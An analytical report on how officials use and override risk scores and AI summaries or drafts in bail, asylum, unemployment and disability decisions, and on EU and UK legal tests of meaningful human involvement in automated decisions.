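The unaided disagreement rate, which most agencies lack, is 30.1% here (middle column; *d* in the example of the two offices). Showing commissioners the recommendation cut disagreement by 5.6 percentage points, so they gave up about 19% of their disagreements and acted on the other 81%. Given sampling error, the share they gave up could be anywhere from about 6% to 32%. The 19% estimate may also be too low because the same commissioners decided cases both with and without scores.

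*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial in Utah with 9,855 cases, in which judges decided from paper files without a hearing. They disagreed with the tool in about 58% of cases when they couldn't see its recommendation and 52% when they could. Seeing the recommendation therefore reduced their disagreements by roughly a tenth, an even smaller reduction than in the previous trial.

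When they disagreed with the tool, however, Dane County's commissioners were mostly more lenient, while Utah's judges mostly demanded bail where the tool recommended release without it. Making the tool harder to override would therefore have increased the use of cash bail in Dane County and reduced it in Utah.

### The pull of a recommended default

A trial that hides both the score and the recommendation cannot separate their effects on the judge's decision. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* separates them using a natural experiment in Kentucky, where bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%.

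Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. If a released man commits a robbery, the judge may face less blame if the official recommendation was to release him. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models the same idea mathematically, treating the recommendation as a default that the decision-maker has a disincentive to depart from. A judge can therefore follow a recommendation without believing it, much like the Polish counsellors who criticised the profiles but left them unchanged.

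A recommendation can decide the outcome without the official deferring to it, though. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing where the prosecution wanted $300 in cash from a man with three pending cases and the defence wanted a signature bond. The official called it "a close call" and followed the assessment, which favoured the bond. He had heard both sides and could have gone either way, so the assessment did not necessarily override a view he had formed.

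The influence of pretrial tools on decisions may also weaken over time. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, reviews earlier studies and reports that these tools often have a negligible effect on how many people courts jail, and that any benefit shrinks, sometimes within months. An evaluation in the first months could therefore overstate the lasting effect.

### Officers who change the score first

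In many places a pretrial officer prepares the assessment before a judge sees it. Riley interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions to find out how and why these officers depart from the tool.

Riley defines an override as anything an officer does to change the tool's inputs or outputs, and sorts overrides by whether they are formal and whether they leave a digital trace. In Virginia, an officer who thinks the recommendation is wrong can formally change it, but must give the court written reasons. Other overrides happen earlier and leave no such record. For example, one item on the Virginia tool is whether the defendant has a job, defined as at least 20 hours of work a week or equivalent caring duties. One officer thought the item was about whether people had structure in their lives, so he didn't care whether the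 work came with tax forms. A stricter colleague might give the same defendant a worse score.

The officers' motives were moral, political or professional. Some felt that the tool went against their sense of duty to the defendants they interviewed. Officers are supposed to look after defendants' welfare and also report defendants' failings to the court, and a fixed questionnaire doesn't settle which duty comes first.

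Jail staff can influence the result too. Virginia's tool requires an interview with the defendant, and officers suspected that some guards falsely reported refusals because arranging interviews was a nuisance. The judge then gets no score and may infer that the defendant was uncooperative. A log comparing the recommendation with the judge's decision would not show any of this, just as Poland's log did not show that counsellors changed answers to get the profile they wanted. Research interviews can't establish how common such influence is, but judges who appear to follow the algorithm may partly be following a pretrial officer's judgment.

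### No outcomes for people in jail

Judges in these studies kept a good deal of influence, but it is harder to tell whether they used it well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tried to find out, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city with its own risk algorithm. The algorithm recommended detention for the roughly 16% of defendants with the top score for new crime. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of recommendations to release, or 18% of recommendations overall.

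Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or get arrested again. The algorithm would also have released 80, but only 70 of them are the same people. Researchers know how those 70 behaved but not how the other 10 would have behaved, because the judge kept them in jail. This is the selective-outcomes problem, and it affects any agency whose decisions determine which outcomes it can observe. For instance, the British benefits department never learns whether a claimant it refused an advance would have repaid it.

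Judges may have had good reasons for releasing people that don't appear in the data, so comparing only released defendants would not solve the problem. Angelova and colleagues instead relied on the court's almost random assignment of judges to cases within each shift, which gave every judge a similar mix of defendants. If one judge had released everyone below a certain risk score, the misconduct rate among those people would also be the true rate for other judges' defendants below that score.

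No single judge was that lenient at every score, so the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that the misconduct rate would be 14.7% if judges released everyone, and 13.8% if they released everyone the algorithm recommended releasing. They repeated this at other cut-offs to get the misconduct rate expected under the algorithm at each level of leniency.

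They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the algorithm also released 80%, starting with the lowest scores. A judge who prefers to release fewer people than the algorithm recommends, but ranks them in the same order, matches it exactly. Any difference therefore reflects which defendants the judge chose to release.

### Nine judges in ten

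For about 90% of the judges, the defendants they released had a higher misconduct rate than those the algorithm would have released. The gap averaged 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 offences a year across the city. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% in the version published in the Review of Economic Studies. The figure is a share of judges, so it doesn't mean that 90% of overrides were wrong.

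The extrapolation could be mistaken, but the main result held when the researchers relied on it less. They extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumptions most favourable to judges about everyone else, and at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The share rose to 95% when they replaced the city's simple scoring rule with a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

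A second finding is less certain. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have done by choosing at random, with a margin of error from about 42% to 97%. This finding depends heavily on the estimate of a 14.7% misconduct rate across all defendants. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released went on to misbehave. For the overall rate to be only 14.7%, the rate among jailed defendants would have to be about 9%, well below the rate among those released. That would be surprising, because judges jailed high-scoring defendants far more often than low-scoring ones. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so the rate among jailed defendants could be anywhere from zero to about 20%.

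### What the better judges do differently

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. This doesn't seem to be luck, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. To see what set them apart, Angelova and colleagues classed judges as less skilled if they had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and as skilled otherwise. Although this definition of skill is generous, the skilled group's misconduct rate was on average 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the less skilled group's was 3.5 points above.

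Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores, and gave similar weight to the criminal record. In signal detection terms, they differed in sensitivity but not in threshold. Experience, sex, race and party made no detectable difference to who was in the skilled group. Police work was the only background that did, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in that group.

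The difference lay in how judges used information the algorithm didn't have. Less skilled judges were more likely to jail people who lived out of state or had no phone number, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were more likely to release people whom a pretrial officer had flagged as a threat to others or for another aggravating factor, although these flags did predict misconduct. They also set cash bail more often, without information about what the defendant could afford. Skilled judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for addiction.

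Less skilled judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of a defendant accused of committing a killing or another very violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. Skilled judges' release rates hardly changed.

Twenty-eight of the judges answered a survey, in which the less skilled ones said they put more weight on race and less on mental health, addiction and money. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, treats the evidence on what distinguishes the better judges as suggestive because there were only 62 judges. That seems right, because even with a large number of cases, claims about types of judge depend on the number of judges.

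### Why Dane County seems to point the other way

Ben-Michael and colleagues compared three ways of deciding in Dane County: the commissioner alone, the commissioner with the score, and the score alone. They counted two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again, and requiring cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond.

The second kind is subject to the selective-outcomes problem, but the lottery helps because both halves of the trial should contain the same share of people who would be arrested again on a signature bond. If the group with scores has two fewer such people per hundred cases out on signature bonds, two more must have received cash bail. The researchers could therefore calculate how the score changed the number of mistakes without knowing the total. They could only calculate a range for the comparison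 with the score alone, because no hearing left the decision to the score.

Seeing the score did not significantly change how often commissioners were wrong. The score alone did worse than the commissioners, because following it would have meant demanding cash from many more people who didn't need to pay it. If an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest, the commissioners were clearly better. At lower ratios the results were inconclusive, and the score was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried. The researchers also had Llama 3, a language model that is now well out of date, decide from the same short list of facts, and its decisions were also harsher than the commissioners'.

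Judges did worse than the algorithm in one place and better in another, but the results are less contradictory than they look because the studies made different comparisons. In cases where commissioners couldn't see its recommendation, Dane County's tool recommended cash bail 36% of the time, while the commissioners demanded it 25% of the time. A tool that recommends bail more often will also recommend it unnecessarily more often, even if it ranks people just as well. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by setting the algorithm's release rate to match each judge's. Dane County's tool might have matched the commissioners if its formula had been more lenient, in which case the fault lay with the people who set the formula rather than with the prediction.

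The prediction also had problems. In the final results, which Danser and colleagues published in January 2024, people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low ones. The score did affect decisions. Among people who scored 5 for new crime, commissioners gave signature bonds in 45% of cases when they saw the assessment and 58% when they didn't. But 28% of people in the group with assessments were accused of a new crime, compared with 27% in the group without, and there was no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. The county ended the randomization before these results were published. In a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that from January 2020 every eligible defendant in custody would get an assessment.

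### Whether judges were aiming at something else

The most serious objection to scoring judges against an algorithm is that a judge who looks inaccurate may have been trying to do something other than prevent the outcome the researchers counted. Angelova and colleagues tested several versions of this objection.

Matching release rates already accounts for differences in how lenient judges are. Some judges might also care mainly about violent crime and little about missed court dates, but most still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes, or only violent ones. When they weighted each offence by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse.

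Accepting more misconduct in return for treating racial groups more equally also doesn't explain the less accurate judges' poor results. About a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants who posed the same risk, but these tended to be the more accurate judges. A general preference for certain kinds of defendant doesn't explain the poor results either, at least for the kinds the researchers could check. When defendants were grouped by race, age, education or seriousness of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group.

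These tests leave out some aims that many people would think reasonable. A judge may release a single mother with a fairly high score because jail would put her children into care, and jail a man with a lower score who has no dependants. Angelova and colleagues did not test for family or employment. They answer that the city's law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge with other aims is failing at the legal task even if she predicts well. That answer is fair for this city's bail hearings, but it doesn't apply to sentencing, as they acknowledge, or to agencies whose officials must weigh several things at once.

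Even a judge who cares only about misconduct can have a good reason to depart from a risk score. Imai and colleagues point out that the score predicts what happens without an intervention, not what the intervention would change. Suppose one man will miss court whether or not he has paid bail, and another will miss it only if he has no money at stake. Bail affects only whether the second man appears. Yet if a commissioner gives the first man a signature bond, that decision counts as a mistake in the Dane County comparison. Danser and colleagues estimate that bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of the people arrested in the county. If so, most of the bail decisions that count as correct prevented no misconduct, and better prediction could not have improved outcomes much.

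Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that would account for both possible outcomes, but they have not built one for courts to use. Judges still have to guess who would respond to bail, and no study here measures how well they guess.

### Influence and accuracy

The city's judges still influence bail decisions, since they depart from the algorithm in nearly one case in five. Most of them would do better on the measure the law tells them to use if they had less influence. An agency that treats frequent overrides as proof of good human oversight could be protecting decisions that put more people at risk and jail others for having an out-of-state address.

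But the city's overrides are weak evidence about deliberation, because judges there usually decided from the pretrial report before the hearing began. The hearings generally took less than five minutes, the judge typically asked the defendant nothing, and the prosecutor was almost never present. The judges had full power to reach a different result but very little opportunity to weigh the case. The 2.4 points are the loss from letting judges override an algorithm under those conditions, and the loss might be smaller if they heard arguments first. Dane County's commissioners heard from both sides and compared better with their tool, but the places differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to the hearings.

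Taking discretion away from all judges would also lose the decisions of those who beat the algorithm. Letting only the skilled judges override it would be a compromise, but Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify those judges reliably, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge. A benefits office with a dozen caseworkers would have even less chance of sorting them fairly by skill.

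They suggest instead adding the useful extra information to the algorithm and giving judges regular feedback on how the people they released behaved. That feedback would be incomplete, because a judge would hear about every release that went wrong but never about the people she jailed unnecessarily. In the Colorado child protection trial, staff with the score seem to have made better choices without following it more closely, so greater accuracy does not always require people to give up influence over decisions.

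## Time savings from AI in asylum, unemployment and disability cases

A judge can reject the recommendation that comes with a bail score, but generative AI often gives an official something harder to dispute, such as a summary of the evidence or a finished draft of the decision. Agencies adopt these tools largely to save time, so they tend to publish figures on minutes saved. We can't tell from those figures alone whether officials deliberate less, because that depends on what they used to do in those minutes.

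### How a summary can settle a case

Suppose an asylum seeker describes two arrests in a long interview, and the summary leaves out the second, when police beat him. An official who relies on the summary may, after thinking carefully, conclude that one brief arrest was not persecution and refuse the claim. The problem won't show up in the override rate, because the log contains no recommendation to compare with her decision, and the time she took to decide may look normal.

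A draft contains a recommendation, but it also changes the official's task from writing reasons to checking them. An official who has to write down why she disbelieved a witness may discover that she has no good reason, but she may never notice this if the draft already contains a well-worded reason.

Some of the work these tools save involves little judgment, such as finding the right policy document or typing out a claimant's details. Reading testimony involves much more. A tool that cuts a case from 90 minutes to 60 could therefore leave deliberation untouched or remove most of it.

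### The Home Office's asylum pilots

The Home Office piloted two tools between May and December 2024, according to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). One uses a large language model to summarise interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other is a chat-based assistant that finds and summarises the department's information about applicants' home countries.

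| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Officials in the comparison group | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Respondents who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

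The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the time the comparison group spent reviewing transcripts, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. Officials reported the times themselves, and the Home Office chose offices that were available rather than representative. Each comparison group for the summaries had only 15 officials, so a few slow readers could have changed the result noticeably.

Technical specialists checked every summary before officials saw it, and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. This protected applicants, but the pilot therefore tested the tool without its worst summaries. Officials would receive about 90 faulty summaries per 1,000 cases if the department dropped the check. If it kept the check, it would have to subtract the specialists' time from the 23 minutes saved.

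Even after this filtering, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, and only 42% of survey respondents thought they contained the right amount of information. If both percentages come from the 26 survey responses, they represent 6 and 11 people.

The Home Office measured decision quality by having assessors review a sample of decisions. They upheld a similar proportion in both groups and attributed none of the failures to the tool. But the evaluation doesn't give the sample size or the proportions, so it is unclear how large a difference the assessors could have missed. It also doesn't report whether they read the full transcripts, which they would have needed to do to notice evidence that a summary left out.

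None of the 11 officials interviewed about the summaries thought the tool had influenced their decisions. The Home Office says it could not have done so, because it does not replace any stage of the process. This is hard to reconcile with the time savings. If officials read the transcripts as closely as before, they must have saved the 23 minutes when refreshing their memories and finding their place, which is roughly how some users described the benefit. But the summaries gave no page references, and some interviewees said they saved little time as a result. Officials who checked the summaries against the transcripts may therefore have saved the least.

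The policy search tool is less worrying. It saved officials about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision, mostly time spent looking things up. It gave references, and the Home Office designed it so that officials still had to open the full policy document. About 79% of survey respondents were confident that the tool represented those documents accurately.

### What has happened since the asylum pilots

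The Home Office recommended a full evaluation after deployment, but outsiders have little information about how officials now use the tools. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), a briefing by the British digital rights group Open Rights Group, calls for an independent inspection and comprehensive guidance for caseworkers. Open Rights Group also reports that the policy search tool is available to all asylum decision-makers. An undated ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page said the department had not yet rolled out the summary tool for operational use. But *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, from SOAS, a university in London, describes both tools as now entering the asylum process and says that applicants are not told when officials use them.

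Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful* reports that there are no public data on how many claims officials decide with AI assistance. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office allowed the Home Office to withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). As with the Home Office's enforcement tools, outsiders can't calculate the indicators.

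### Nevada's five-minute rulings

When someone in Nevada appeals a decision about unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. In September 2024 the state's employment department announced that a Google system would draft these rulings from hearing transcripts and documents, using a database of unemployment law and earlier appeals. The department promised that a referee would review every draft, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. A referee who disagreed with a draft would revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy.

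Its time estimates have changed since then. The later figures come from Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) and The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

| | Writing a ruling without AI | AI draft | Referee's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Several hours | 5 minutes in some cases, with no separate figure for review | |
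| May 2025 | 15 minutes to a day | 2 minutes | 3–5 minutes |
| March 2026 | 10 minutes to several hours | 5 minutes | 10–30 minutes |

On the March 2026 figures, an appeal would take 15 to 35 minutes with the tool. A case that took three hours by hand would be at least 2 hours and 25 minutes shorter, but the simplest cases would take longer than before. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the savings would happen only "if the review is very cursory". That warning is fair for simple cases but too strong for complex ones, where a good draft would spare referees legal research and writing that can take hours.

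Referees attend the hearing, so they can notice when a draft misrepresents testimony they remember. An official working from an asylum summary may lack this protection. Referees need it because a five-hour hearing could produce about 45,000 words of transcript, which would take three hours to read, and even a 30-minute review leaves no time for that. The department could strengthen the protection with little extra work by asking referees to record a provisional result before opening the draft, which would also give every case a blind review.

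The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation announced benefits from the tool before launching it. Its award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), says that the tool cut turnaround times by up to 75% and freed referees to concentrate on witness credibility and legal interpretation. But The Nevada Independent reported in March 2026 that the launch was still weeks away, so these benefits can't have come from routine use. The smaller backlog doesn't show that the tool worked either. It had already fallen from more than 40,000 appeals to fewer than 5,000 by September 2024, according to the department's director.

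Problems with accuracy caused the delay. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to use all the documents. The director says the department has fixed these problems. Under the contract, 90% of the tool's rulings had to be correct in the judgment of state workers. If the tool only just meets that standard, an override rate far below 10% would be a warning sign that reviewers are missing errors.

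Investigating every disagreement would give the department an override rate, but it could discourage referees from disagreeing. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, argues that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts becomes "the bottleneck" in a process built for speed. That is a plausible prediction rather than a finding. If a referee misses an invented fact, the claimant may have trouble correcting it, because a Nevada court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact.

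By September 2026 the department had begun using the technology, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). State senator Dina Neal said nobody had reviewed where the system had failed or where automation bias might have occurred. Lawmakers plan to consider an oversight bill in the session beginning in February 2027.

### Software that checks the official's draft

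The US Social Security Administration (SSA) uses software to check disability decisions after people have written them. Its Insight tool flags about 30 kinds of possible error, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022). For example, it can compare an age-related rule cited in a decision with the claimant's date of birth. Staff in hearing offices use it on drafts before a judge issues them, and analysts in the appeals office use it on decisions already issued. Insight doesn't propose an outcome or a remedy, and staff see an on-screen reminder to treat a flag as a starting point for their own analysis.

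The agency was similarly careful with a model that predicted which claimants would win. It moved the likely winners up the queue but hid the predictions from the people deciding the cases.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019) describes an internal study of about 50,000 cases in the appeals office. Analysts who used the Insight software recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't. Reviewing officials sent back 12.6% of users' cases for more work, compared with 21.5% of non-users' cases, and users' cases finished 4.7 days sooner. These results suggest that software can increase scrutiny without slowing cases down. But analysts chose whether to use Insight, so more careful analysts may have chosen it more often. The 4.7-day difference also includes time when cases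 were waiting, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent working on them.

The inspector general's own survey asked 274 users how Insight affected their processing time.

| | Appeals office | Hearing offices |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | 75 | 7 |
| No change | 66 | 32 |
| Slower | 15 | 16 |
| Other answer | 48 | 15 |

In the hearing offices, users who said Insight slowed them down outnumbered those who said it sped them up by more than two to one. One user said this was because most flags appear after the work is complete, so fixing a problem means rewriting part of the decision. Longer decision times here may be a sign of deliberation, and a manager who rewarded speed would encourage staff to ignore the flags.

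Insight could still weaken scrutiny if writers stopped looking for errors it doesn't check for. In one decision, a user found legal errors that Insight had not flagged, and a fifth of users considered its flags inaccurate. The inspector general could not determine whether Insight had improved draft decisions or reduced the number of decisions the appeals office sent back to judges, because SSA had not collected the necessary data.

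### Where the saved minutes go

Decision time alone can't show whether a tool reduces deliberation. In a hypothetical case, an official spends 60 minutes searching and typing and 40 minutes weighing the evidence. If a tool halves the searching and typing, the total falls from 100 minutes to 70, but the official still spends 40 minutes weighing the evidence.

| | Searching and typing | Weighing | Decision time | Cases in 1,000 minutes |
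|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 60 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| Saved time returns to the case | 30 | 70 | 100 | 10 |
| Saved time goes into more cases | 30 | 40 | 70 | 14 |
| Manager doubles the quota | 30 | 20 | 50 | 20 |

Deliberation rises most when decision time stays the same. It doesn't change when time per case falls to 70 minutes, but it halves when the time falls further to 50. An agency that reported only "time per case cut by 50%" would credit the tool with the effect of the quota.

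One reason to expect quotas to rise is the political scientist Michael Lipsky's argument, cited by Haim and Vaithianathan, that front-line agencies tend to use extra capacity to do more work of the same quality. SSA's appeals office partly fits this pattern. Its staff completed 94 cases each in 2009 and 161 in 2017, after managers introduced productivity standards and faster training. Most of that increase came before Insight arrived. But the office also moved about 6% of its staff to longer-term analytical projects, including the work that led to Insight, so some of the capacity went towards quality.

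More recent figures are harder to interpret. Ortis (2026), SSA's head of disability adjudication, says in the letter *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* that examiners clear 13% more cases per week and judges complete nearly 20% more per day. If judges work the same hours, they spend about a sixth less time on each case. The letter doesn't attribute the increases to AI or give an error rate, so the judges may be spending less time on paperwork, deliberation or both.

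To find out, an agency would need to record what officials do during a case as well as how long it takes. Glaze and colleagues recommend logging staff activity automatically, perhaps with a promise not to use the data to evaluate individuals. The log could show how long officials spent in a search window and how long they had the evidence open, but it couldn't distinguish reading the evidence from weighing it, because people do both at once. The agency would therefore still need to check whether decisions had become better or worse.

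### Staff cuts and the time left for review

Time savings can also become an argument for employing fewer people. Suppose ten reviewers share 240 drafts a day and each has six hours to check them, which allows 15 minutes per draft. If four reviewers leave and the workload stays the same, the remaining six have 9 minutes per draft. That is less than the minimum Nevada expects a review to take, but the agency can still report a review rate of 100%.

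In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the US Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that he was talking about letting AI agents do work and report back. He wanted agents to have minimal privileges, and would let them run without a person only on well-analysed networks with good risk management and continuous monitoring. He was not proposing to decide benefit claims this way, and an official from the border agency at the same event favoured keeping humans in the loop. The remark is stronger evidence that staff cuts can make human review impractical than that any agency has stopped using it for decisions about individuals.

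Agencies that do decide claims face similar pressure. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* reports that SSA sought money for AI tools, including one that analyses medical language, because records were growing more complex while staff resources remained limited. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, officials said in July 2026 that AI would not replace claims processors, but *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports a congresswoman's statement that some employees had seen the technology produce incorrect information. Correcting such errors takes staff time that a forecast of savings can easily leave out. In the National Academy of Social Insurance's *National Academy Task Force on AI, Emerging Tech & Disability Benefits*, a co-leader of the task force said that until SSA has put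 the group's safeguards into practice, it should not cut staff on the assumption that AI can fill the gap.

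## Legal tests of meaningful human involvement

An agency may be breaking the law, as well as making worse decisions, if its reviewers have too little time to read the drafts they approve. European data protection law gives people extra protection when software alone decides about them, and someone who approves the software's result without considering it doesn't count as a human decision-maker. Courts and regulators therefore need a way to tell whether a reviewer considered the result or only signed off on it.

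### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The leading judgment on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The court treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

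There are three exceptions. Software may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. Public agencies will usually need the third exception, and the authorising law must give people at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view, and to challenge the decision.

An agency can avoid all these requirements by keeping a person in the process, which gives it a reason to describe its software as advisory. European regulators tried to prevent this with guidelines adopted in 2017. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* that human involvement has to be meaningful and "not a token review". The Dutch Data Protection Authority quotes the same guidelines, under which an organisation cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement".

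Regulators can enforce the article most easily when no human reviewed the decision. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator announced a fine of €824,990,000 for Uber, whose software had suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," its deputy chair said, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The regulator classed the decisions as fully automated, and Uber has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Like Michigan's automated fraud findings, such cases have a review rate of zero, so they give little guidance on whether an official who looks at each file for 15 seconds is meaningfully involved.

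### What it means to draw strongly on a score

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that only its clients made the decisions.

A German court asked the CJEU whether the score could itself be an automated decision if a client "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU said yes, relying on the German court's finding that banks refused consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score was insufficient. The score therefore had a "determining role", even though the refusal formally came from the bank.

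The CJEU did not say what percentage counts as "almost all", but its reasoning suggests calculating how often a low score leads to refusal. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications. It refuses 97 of the 100 applicants with low scores, and also refuses 300 of the 900 with good scores, for other reasons. The bank has overridden the score in 303 cases, or 30%, so its decisions look independent. But only 3% of applicants with low scores get a loan. An agency defending itself under SCHUFA should therefore publish separate override rates for favourable and unfavourable recommendations.

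Even the 97% is weak evidence of how the bank's staff made their decisions, since they might have refused the same people after judging each application unaided. The court's phrase "draws strongly" implies causation, but the evidence for it was a pattern of agreement. An agency would need a blind review to show that its officials had agreed independently.

The court had a practical reason for interpreting "decision" broadly. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given her one because it didn't know how the score worked. An agency that both calculates a score and makes the decision can't claim not to know how the score works, so it is less clear how far the judgment applies to it.

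Agencies should still pay attention to the court's broad view of what a decision is. In August 2025 the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, urged the tax authority to make a plan for assessing its automated selection tools against Article 22 (*Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). Selection for a check can harm someone by itself, as it did when Dutch parents waited months for childcare benefit. If the selection counts as a significant decision, an official's careful review of the file afterwards doesn't add human involvement to that decision.

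Rijo reports that the CJEU later ruled, in February 2025, that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision. An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret must make its case to the regulator or court instead of refusing to answer. The ruling partly addresses the explainability gap where agencies can explain a decision but won't, though only if the decision was automated.

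### Britain's new articles

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Articles 22A to 22D replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The new articles don't apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). Organisations may now generally automate significant decisions if they tell people about them and let people make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, including health data, which matters for disability benefits.

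The new law defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In most cases, this test now determines which safeguards an agency must provide rather than whether it may automate the decision.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, a chapter of draft guidance from March 2026, gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should assess the decision when the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, have discretion and authority to change it, understand the system and its limits, and take the relevant data into account. Reviewers should do this for every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved.

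These criteria would matter for the British advances model, because the ICO gives approving access to a benefit as an example of a decision with legal effect. If software alone approves low-risk requests, checking a random sample of them doesn't make the rest human decisions, and DWP would owe those claimants the safeguards. Few people would contest an approval, so the practical effect is probably small, but DWP's statement that humans make all payment decisions matters legally. The test is also relevant to Privacy International's complaint about British immigration tools.

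The ICO also doesn't count designing the system as meaningful involvement, because it happens before there is any case to decide. Only entering the data doesn't count either, so a Polish counsellor who only read out the questions and ticked the answers would fail the test. It is less clear how the ICO would treat a counsellor who chose the answers to get a particular profile, since she influenced the outcome but left a misleading record.

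The ICO's definition of a decision may leave a more serious gap. In the ICO's view, software does not make a decision if it only applies a rule a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. An agency could try to describe Robodebt that way, because people had chosen the averaging rule in advance. The ICO has a good answer, since averaging involves assessing someone's income and the ICO lists penalties and charges among decisions with legal effect. But it would be safer to include this answer in the final guidance.

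That final guidance is late. The consultation closed in May 2026, and the ICO had indicated that it would publish the final version that summer, according to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described the guidance as "forthcoming" on 13 November. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

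Organisations mostly classify their own systems. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, notes that many call them "decision support", and infers that automated decisions are rare because people remain involved. But according to Inside Privacy, the ICO's research on recruitment, published the same month, found that many employers used this label when there was often no meaningful human involvement. The impact assessment also cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs. Given the recruitment findings, this figure is better evidence of how organisations describe their checks than of what the checks achieve.

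### What the Dutch guidance adds

The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention on 23 July 2025. The regulator asks for manageable workloads, suitable timing, real authority to override, and monitoring that includes override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

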